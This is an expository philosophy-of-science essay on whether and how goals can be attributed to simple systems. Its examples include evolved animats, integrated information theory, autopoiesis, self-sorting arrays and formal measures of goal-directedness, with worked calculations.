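The computer gave each animat 128 trials and scored it by the fraction it got right. Each animat's genome specified its wiring and rules, and the computer used the scores to select among the 100 animats in each generation. The first animats had no connections. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 independent populations had reached a perfect score. In six of the 13, the hidden elements affected each other in a loop. In the other seven, signals between elements ran only one way, and Albantakis calls these controllers feedforward.

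### What "tries to catch" predicts

Saying that a perfect animat "tries to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3" correctly predicts the result of every trial. But as Albantakis points out, the experimenters also used this rule for selection. An animat counts as perfect only if it fits the description, so the description fits every perfect animat, whatever is inside it.

The description is less useful for anything the experimenters did not select for. Albantakis and colleagues note that a controller could sort the blocks by avoiding whatever switches on both sensors and following everything else. Such an animat would follow a block two units wide, which can't cover both sensors, and avoid one four units wide. A description that mentions only sizes 1 and 3 doesn't predict either response. This is Okasha's objection to behavioural accounts of goals, that the same movements fit more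 than one goal.

More detailed accounts do not work well either. An animat may seem to determine a block's size and direction first and then follow it or move away, but Albantakis says that such accounts fail for some starting positions and some animats. A researcher can, however, calculate every step from the wiring and rules.

Both controllers have the selected-effect function of catching narrow blocks, because catching them got their ancestors copied. Albantakis asks instead whether the goal means anything to the animat itself.

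### Information for the observer

One might expect an animat with this goal to carry information about blocks. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) proposed a measure of such information:

*R* = H(*E*:*M*|*S*).

Here *E* is the state of the environment, *M* the state of the hidden elements and motors, and *S* the state of the sensors. *R* is the information that *M* gives about *E* beyond what *S* already gives. Suppose a block is equally likely to be drifting left or right, and the sensors don't indicate which. If a hidden element always records the direction correctly, *R* is 1 bit. If the element is correct three times out of four, *R* is about 0.19 bits. For a camera, *R* is zero, because its internal state holds no information about the environment beyond what its sensor supplies.

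Marstaller and colleagues evolved larger controllers, with ten hidden elements, on a similar task. Average *R* rose during evolution, though according to Albantakis it reached only about 0.6 bits. Controllers with higher *R* tended to score better if they were made of logic gates, but there was no significant correlation among those made of artificial neurons.

Albantakis has two objections to using *R* as evidence of a goal. *R* measures a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the information affects what the animat does. Someone also has to choose what *E* includes. Marstaller and colleagues reduced 1,600 possible situations to four yes-or-no questions: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the right, whether it is large, and whether it is moving right. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own bias. Albantakis concludes that *R* measures information that is meaningful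 to the investigator but may not be meaningful to the animat.

Researchers can deal with the first objection by tracing what causes an animat's movements. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, did this for animats on the same task. In one example, an animat moved right because one sensor was on and two hidden elements were off. In successful animats with only one working sensor, hidden elements accounted for a larger share of the immediate causes of movement than in animats with two. So hidden elements do affect behaviour, and this method doesn't require them to form a loop.

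The second objection shows only that *R* can't settle the question. Investigators also choose the categories when they look for a map of a maze in a rat's brain, but their choice doesn't show that the rat has no map.

### Integrated information as a criterion

Albantakis looks instead at how an animat's elements constrain one another. An AND gate with two inputs, for example, switches on only if both inputs were on, so when it is on, it rules out three of the four possible past states of its inputs, whatever categories an observer has in mind.

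To decide which elements form one thing, she uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount of constraint lost when one cuts the system where the loss is smallest. For two elements, A and B, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Replace the signals from A to B with random noise, and work out how much less the system's present state constrains its past and future states.
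2. Restore those signals and do the same to the signals from B to A.
3. Take the smaller of the two losses.

If A and B affect each other, each cut normally loses something and Φ is above zero. If A affects B but B doesn't affect A, the cut from B to A loses nothing and Φ is zero. Albantakis counts a set of elements as an entity in its own right if its Φ is above zero and higher than that of any overlapping set.

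In the controller with feedback, the two hidden elements together meet this standard. The entity excludes the sensors, because no other element affects them, and the motors, because they affect no other element. Nothing in the feedforward controller qualifies. Albantakis calls it "a cascade of switches", and any boundary around part of it would be drawn by an observer. On her view, only an entity that meets the standard can have a goal of its own, so the feedforward controller can't have one.

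She doesn't conclude that the other controller has a goal. Its two hidden elements have at most three mechanisms (each element alone and the pair), which could at best distinguish "same" from "different". She writes that the animats are still a long way from agents with intrinsic goals. A Φ above zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for having a goal.

Feedback gave no clear advantage on this task, and one lineage's score jumped when it lost its loop. On a harder task, in which animats had to catch blocks of widths 3 and 6 and avoid widths 4 and 5, every animat that scored above 90 per cent had an integrated core. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) explain that integrated brains fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections. This is a reason for small brains to evolve feedback, but it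 doesn't show that feedback brings goals, and Albantakis accepts that a large enough feedforward controller could in principle solve any task.

### Objections to the criterion

The criterion is based on a theory of consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) starts from properties it attributes to every experience, such as unity, and turns each into a requirement on physical causes. Someone who thinks a system can have goals without experience has little reason to accept those requirements as conditions for having a goal.

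The theory is also contested as an account of consciousness. In *Integrated information theory*, a fairly sympathetic assessment, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) credit the theory with inspiring experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse. As the theory predicts, the response is more varied and widespread in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, though other theories arguably predict this too. But these experiments do not measure Φ, and Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ has no well-defined value for a brain. The formula for Φ uses the probability of each next state given only the present one, whereas the next state of a brain, as researchers usually model it, also depends on earlier states. Researchers have calculated Φ only for toy systems such as the animats. The criterion can therefore be applied to animats but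 not to rats, which are much more likely to have goals.

Even the verdict on the animats is uncertain. Barrett and colleagues present the theory as being about patches of physical matter, but the animats' elements are simulated. A strict application would therefore examine the circuits of the computer running the simulation, which may have been much the same for both controllers. Albantakis herself says that information must be physically instantiated to be causally relevant.

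The definition of Φ has also changed. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system has causal power over itself only if its present state leaves alternatives open. They measure this on the effect side by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the next state that the system specifies, and integrated information can't exceed that figure. The animats' rules are deterministic, so *p* is 1 and −log *p* is 0. Applied to their individual elements, the new definition gives both controllers a score of zero. (Grouping elements into larger units could change this.)

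The revision also changes how the theory treats a single element with a connection back to itself, which matters for the feedforward controllers. In the example Albantakis and colleagues show, each of the two hidden elements has such a loop, which gives it memory. The 2014 version of the theory ignored these loops because a single element can't be cut in two. Mayner and colleagues count a single element as a whole. Under their rule, an element that keeps its present state with probability *p* (above one half) and otherwise switches scores the smaller of *p* log₂(2*p*) and −log₂ *p*. The score peaks at 0.427 when *p* is 0.744. If the animats' elements were slightly unreliable, a "cascade of switches" might therefore contain two tiny entities instead of none.

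Another objection is that the criterion can classify two systems differently even when they behave identically. The animats only come close to showing this, because their scores are equal but their movements are not all the same. The seven feedforward controllers showed only two patterns of behaviour, while the six with feedback all behaved differently. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) provides an exact case by taking a system of three logic gates with feedback and constructing a feedforward system that goes through the same sequence of states under different labels. The first has Φ above zero and the second has Φ of zero, but this difference does not affect the computation.

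Albantakis would accept this, since she holds that whether a system can have goals depends on what it is, not what it does. But then no behavioural test could confirm her verdict. Both systems would respond identically even if an experimenter put obstacles in their way or changed the effects of their actions. On this criterion, knowing that a system can have goals doesn't help predict its behaviour.

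Knowing that something is an entity also doesn't reveal what its goal is. The entity in the feedback controller consists of two hidden elements and excludes the sensors and motors, so it isn't the thing that catches blocks. The same problem arises with a grid of inactive logic gates, which Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's experience would be minimal, an empty space that never changes. That may help the theory of consciousness, but the grid would still be a highly integrated entity with no goal.

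### Goals that come from staying in existence

On a rival view, a system has goals of its own when it must act to keep itself in existence. The view grew out of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's work on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually makes its own parts. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Tom Froese, among others, have developed it. Some of them call their approach enactive, because they think things acquire meaning for an organism through what it does to stay alive.

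Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a living system is precarious because it falls apart if its processes stop, and those processes need food and other resources. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others are bad, whether or not anyone is watching. A bacterium that senses less and less food as it swims changes direction until it heads towards more, whereas a drying river does nothing to replenish itself.

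Staying in existence is not enough to give a system a goal. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour. They object to calling every stable system an agent, because this ignores the difference between norms a system produces and goals an observer or designer assigns to it. They distinguish four properties that other writers often conflate.

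- Autonomy: the system regenerates the parts and constraints that keep it going, while taking in matter from outside.
- Goal-directedness: its activity tends to keep it viable.
- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness: it can rebuild its ways of sensing and acting, and the norms that define its future viability.

Time matters in this account because living parts wear out. An enzyme eventually breaks down, and the cell must make another before the reactions that depend on it stop. Φ, by contrast, describes a system in one state at one moment. López-Díaz and Gershenson also criticise others on their own side. They think Moreno and Mossio risk treating agency as a basic feature of life that needs no explanation, and that a 2009 account co-written by Di Paolo relies too much on self-stabilisation.

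Neither animat has goals by this standard. An animat's elements don't decay, and it doesn't repair them. An animat that misses all 128 blocks is in no worse condition than one that gets every trial right. At the end of each generation the computer discards every animat, including the perfect ones, and keeps only mutated copies of some genomes, so no animat can prolong its own existence by catching a block.

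Catching blocks does help a lineage continue, which is why Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, finds evolved programs an unclear case. One can say that their ultimate goal is to persist, but people designed the environments in which they persist by solving an assigned problem. The bugs in Bedau and Packard's model are harder to classify than the animats, since finding food keeps a bug in existence but a bug doesn't make its own parts.

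The autopoietic view can also treat two systems differently when they behave alike, such as a bacterium and a robot that copies its movements. But a researcher could tell them apart by waiting long enough or damaging both, because only the bacterium would rebuild itself. The view allows nonliving systems to have goals too. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent if it regenerated itself and anticipated events in a comparable way.

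Heylighen applies the view to language models, which he calls allopoietic because they produce something other than themselves. A prompt can neither sustain nor threaten a model, so he concludes that it has no goals of its own and no wish to dominate people. Even if a model has no goals of its own, it could still harm people while pursuing a goal that someone gave it, so the argument from autopoiesis doesn't rule out the scenarios people usually fear. Heylighen argues against those scenarios separately, on the grounds that no machine could compute a realistic utility function (a score for every possible outcome).

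### Whether organisms aim at fitness

Self-maintenance does not easily explain some goals that living things clearly seem to have. For example, a Pacific salmon hastens its own death by swimming upstream to breed. Heylighen avoids the problem by counting reproduction as part of autopoiesis, along with survival and growth. He equates the three with fitness and says that organisms have evolved "an inherent value system that is aimed at maximizing their fitness".

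His own account of how that system works doesn't support this. He adopts Donald Campbell's idea of vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before natural selection can remove the animal that performs it. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a bitter berry, which is often poisonous. Heylighen admits that such mechanisms make mistakes, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous. The animal's behaviour there is directed at sweetness. Past effects on fitness give its liking for sweet things a function, but they don't make fitness its goal. Heylighen also says that organisms never combine their many values into a single measure, so nothing in them need represent the fitness that they supposedly aim to maximise. (Whether selection produces organisms that do maximise it is a separate question, and in general it doesn't.)

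The difference is clear in the animats, whose fitness is the fraction of trials they get right. The computer calculates this fraction from the results, and the animats have no access to it. An animat has only rules that link its sensors, memory and motors, and selection favoured those rules because they raised its fitness.

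## Simple machines described as agents

Albantakis examined the animats' wiring because their behaviour was consistent with more than one goal. Most people who attribute goals can observe only behaviour. Several groups have studied how much behaviour can establish about a system's goals, often using systems so simple that every step is visible.

### Arrays that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) modified three sorting methods taught to computer science students. Normally a single program goes through a list and swaps numbers until they are in order. In the modified version, each number, which the researchers call a cell, runs its own copy of the rule. In bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. The researchers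 compare this to the way a tadpole's facial organs reach their proper places even after someone has scrambled them.

"Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis" uses "goal" in a minimal sense, for a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles. The obstacles were frozen cells. Some of these never started a swap but could be moved by other cells, and others could not move at all.

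The researchers tracked each list's "sortedness", the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell to their left (the first cell always counts). In many runs sortedness fell for a while before it rose further. They call this delayed gratification, and they score it as

*D* = (rise − drop) / drop.

If sortedness falls from 60 to 50 per cent and then climbs to 65, the drop is 10, the rise is 15 and *D* is 0.5. The idea comes from William James, who contrasted magnets, which press uselessly against a piece of wood between them, with Romeo, who goes round a wall to reach Juliet.

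Something that wanders at random also goes backwards at times, so the researchers checked whether the lists went backwards more when there were more obstacles.

| Frozen cells | Average *D*, bubble sort | Average *D*, insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The ordinary versions of these two methods, with one program in control, showed the same upward trend. Selection sort showed no clear trend in either version. Zhang and colleagues find it remarkable that lists backtrack in response to defects even though the code never checks whether a swap has worked.

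But sortedness can fall while every cell is making progress. Here is bubble sort on four numbers.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

In bubble and insertion sort, every swap exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls by exactly one each time, whether or not some cells are frozen. By that count, these lists never move away from their goal, and they behave more like James's magnets than like Romeo. The trend in *D* is a real trend in sortedness. But the term "delayed gratification" suggests that the list gives something up for a later gain, and whether it does depends on the researcher's choice of score.

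The cells in bubble sort also do not get round an immovable cell, because they can swap only with their neighbours. With one immovable cell in the list, bubble sort finished with an average of 1.91 cells smaller than the cell to their left. This is about what one would expect if the numbers on each side of the immovable cell were sorted separately, leaving one break on either side of it. Selection sort lets cells swap at a distance, so they can get past. It left an average of 1.0 cells smaller than the cell to their left, yet it is the method without a clear trend in *D*.

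The researchers also mixed cells that ran different rules. At the start, the chance that a cell's neighbour ran the same rule was 0.5. In a mixture of bubble and selection sort, this chance rose to 0.72, then fell back to 0.5 as the numbers reached their final order. In a control where both labels stood for the same rule, it peaked at 0.65. Zhang and colleagues write that cells running the same rule "act as though they have a strong affinity for each other", though no cell can detect another cell's rule.

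Their own data favour a simpler explanation. Selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps and bubble sort about 2,450, so selection cells may reach their places first and sit together until the others catch up. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with duplicate numbers, so that clusters no longer had to break up at the end. Clustering then lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection sort. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked 13 per cent of the way through, whereas an affinity between cells of the same type should have kept them together there too.

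In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin suggested that cells might prefer neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist, replied that his theory of self-organisation permits this sort of description in terms of purpose but does not require it.

Little criticism of the experiment has been published. The most direct is from a pseudonymous forum user, vladiim, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*. Crediting a podcast episode, *Ep 259* (Hall, 2026), vladiim argues that once each number acts on its own rule, the researchers are studying an agent-based model rather than the familiar algorithm, and that it has been common knowledge since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complicated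 patterns. The objection is fair for the clustering, which needs cells with separate rules, but it does not apply to the backtracking, which the ordinary versions also showed.

Critics with broader objections would reject the vocabulary whatever the data showed. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas people set an algorithm's target. *Biological agency* argues that even for organisms, the claim that agency goes beyond what mechanisms and natural selection explain is unsound and lacks evidence. Neither argument counts against the minimal definition of a goal that Zhang and colleagues adopt, but that definition doesn't justify words like "affinity" or "gratification" either.

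### The as-if approach

Under the minimal definition, a researcher can describe almost any state that a system tends to reach as the system's goal. The as-if approach to agency is stricter because an observer must be able to describe the system consistently as having beliefs and goals, whether or not it really has them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) was inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, but it replaces his test of whether such a description predicts better than a physical one with a test of whether the description is consistent with how the system is known to work.

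Each system is a machine with internal states. At each step, the machine gives an output that depends only on its current state, then receives an input and moves to a new state that depends on the input and the old state. To interpret the machine as an agent, an observer has to supply the following.

- An imagined world with hidden states, and rules for how it changes and what inputs it sends to the machine.
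- A map from each state of the machine to a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state of that world.
- A reward for each combination of a hidden state and an output.

The interpretation must pass two tests. When an input moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. Each output must also have the highest expected total reward given the current belief, with later rewards counting for less. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, because the tests concern consistency, and a consistent reasoner can be wrong. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

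A simple example is a machine at a fork that is mechanically just a switch with two states, L and R. At each step, a lamp flashes on the left or the right. A left flash puts the machine in L, where it turns left, and a right flash puts it in R, where it turns right.

An observer could interpret it as follows. Before each flash, someone places food on one side at random, and the lamp flashes on the food's side 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the food is on the left after a left flash is

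(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

State L can therefore represent 90 per cent confidence that the food is on the left, and state R the same confidence that it is on the right. Someone places the food afresh each time, so earlier flashes are irrelevant and two states are enough. If turning towards the food earns a reward of 1 and turning away earns nothing, turning left in state L earns 0.9 on average and turning right earns 0.1. The switch passes both tests when described as a machine that wants food.

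The switch also passes them under other descriptions. The observer could assume that the lamp is right 60 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent. If the observer assumes instead that it is wrong 90 per cent of the time, state L stands for confidence that the food is on the right, and the machine turns left because it wants to avoid food. The observer could even make every reward equal, so that any output is as good as any other. The switch behaves the same way in all these cases, and nothing inside it supports one description over the others.

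The tests do exclude some descriptions, such as one in which the food stays in the same place for the whole run. Under that description, a machine that starts with equal confidence in left and right should be 90 per cent confident in left after one left flash and 98.8 per cent confident after two, since 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. But the switch is in state L both times, so its state cannot represent both levels of confidence.

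McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave out the internal states and consider only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They also simplify the goal to maximising the probability that some success occurs at least once. The observer again chooses both the goal and the world the system supposedly believes it is in.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every system can be interpreted as acting optimally towards some goal, though the interpretation may be trivial. If nothing in a system's behaviour is random, that behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and world, and generally for many. The three authors say these results call into question whether anyone can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if they are optimal for some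 task. They count the variety of interpretations as a strength of the framework, because taking the intentional stance is optional and can be done in different ways.

One of their theorems shows how closely beliefs and goals are linked in such descriptions. Suppose a prize is in box A with probability 0.6 and in box B with probability 0.4, and a machine can try two boxes but gets no sign of whether it has won. Trying A twice succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while trying A and then B always succeeds. An ordinary reasoner who has tried A and learned nothing would still give A a probability of 0.6. The optimal machine tries B next, as if it believed A had been empty. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", in which the machine's attributed beliefs update by Bayes' rule, but on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

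### How much a goal helps prediction

If everything passes a yes-or-no test, the test cannot be used to rank one attribution above another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure that is closer to Dennett's own test of predictive success. The measure compares two predictions of a system's behaviour, one assuming that the system is pursuing a stated goal and the other that it chooses at random.

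In the paper's running example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can tell which. For the calculation that follows, suppose that the mouse turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time.

1. State the goal as a utility function. Here getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. Work out what pursuit of this goal looks like at every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. In this case the chance of turning towards the cheese is *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β), where β stands for competence. It is 50 per cent when β is 0 and approaches 100 per cent as β grows.
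3. Choose the β that predicts the actual mouse best. That is 1.10, which gives a chance of 90 per cent.
4. Find the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the same figure for random choice.

With logarithms to base 2, the result is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.37 for this mouse. The mouse in their own example finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

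| Chance of turning towards the cheese | Score in bits | Score with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

In the last row, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores as high as one that seeks it, because β can be negative and the cheese still helps to predict what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a minus sign to the score of any system that does worse than chance, although they leave it off for simplicity.

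The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. It also depends on how hard the goal is. In one experiment, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 40 squares towards a target region, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best possible behaviour scored lower as the target became easier to hit. If most ways of behaving reach a goal, reaching it is weak evidence that the system was pursuing it.

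A high score is not evidence of a mind, or even of a complex mechanism. A switch that always turned towards the cheese would score the full 1 bit, more than the mouse. The score also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the possible goals include ones about the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score, because one can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the measure as how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness, and say that a system may have goals even if those variables provide no evidence of them.

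### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from examples like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. No behaviour brings it closer to any cheese, so all behaviours are equally good, and a searching mouse looks the same as a wandering one. They first say this shows that the definition is too permissive, because any system would count as directed at things it cannot influence. They then concede that the measure scores such cases as zero, but object that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours tie.

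They do tie, but at zero, so this grid provides no evidence either way. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may well want cheese, and a researcher can find out by adding some. The test situation therefore has to be chosen carefully, as Dickinson did when he taught rats to dislike the food they had been pressing a lever to get.

Another example has two mice and one piece of cheese. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they decide at the same time. MacDermott and colleagues represent a situation as a causal diagram without loops, but here the two decisions depend on each other. Researchers can use game theory, but they must then assume the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.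 Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure that doesn't account for this will fail to predict what the mice do.

This is a more serious problem, especially for evolving populations, where competitors constantly respond to one another. Splitting the decisions into successive moments would remove the loop, because each mouse could respond only to what the other had already done, but the researcher still would not know what each mouse expects of the other. Still, a quantity can be objective even if it is sometimes too hard to compute.

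Another main worry is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse seeking cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Some of these descriptions lead to different predictions. If someone replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that only wants to stop being hungry should still go for the bread. Other descriptions may lead to the same predictions in every situation that anyone can arrange, and then no behavioural measure can distinguish them.

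Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. A goal may therefore be hard to find in the weights, but they could still contain it, because they determine everything the network does and running the network on a few examples would probably reveal its task.

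Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to study it, rather than a property of the system. That is right, but the score still has a correct value once the model is specified, just as a train's speed does once someone says whether it is relative to the ground or to another train. For the 90 per cent mouse, the stated utility and the two-way fork, the correct score is 0.53 bits, and anyone who reports 0.8 has made a mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings. Their argument still stands in that the person using the measure has to choose the goal and the model. This matters most when someone goes from "this goal predicts the behaviour well" to "this is the system's goal".

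### Reading goals into evolved systems

In evolved systems, as with the perfect animats, a good score on the task used for selection is weak evidence of the organism's goal. It is still very tempting to treat the fitness function as that goal, because the experimenter has already defined it.

Suppose an experimenter evolves robots by placing them at a fork and copying those that turn towards food. In every trial there is a lamp beside the food. After many generations, a robot turns the right way every time. It scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching food and 1 bit for reaching the lamp, and further trials of the same kind will not distinguish the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention this weakness in their measure, which applies to the situations in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour when the situation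 changes.

The experimenter can make such a change by placing the lamp at random, independently of the food. If the robot always follows the lamp, its score for the lamp stays at 1 bit and its score for food drops to 0, because it finds food only half the time. (Always putting the lamp on the opposite side from the food would be a worse test, because the robot would miss the food every time and still score 1 bit for food on the unsigned measure.) The robot was selected by a rule about food, and its turning may have the selected-effect function of getting food, but the description that predicts its behaviour is about the lamp.

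Even this result allows two interpretations in the as-if framework. The robot may want to reach the lamp, or it may want food and believe that food is usually beside the lamp. If a robot that could learn stopped following the lamp after several trips without food, that would favour the second interpretation. A robot with fixed wiring will keep following the lamp whether or not it finds food. An observer can still say that it wants food by adding that it cannot tell whether it has found any, or that it treats each trial as a fresh start. Both interpretations then predict the same turn at every fork, and knowing the fitness function gives the experimenter no reason to prefer either.
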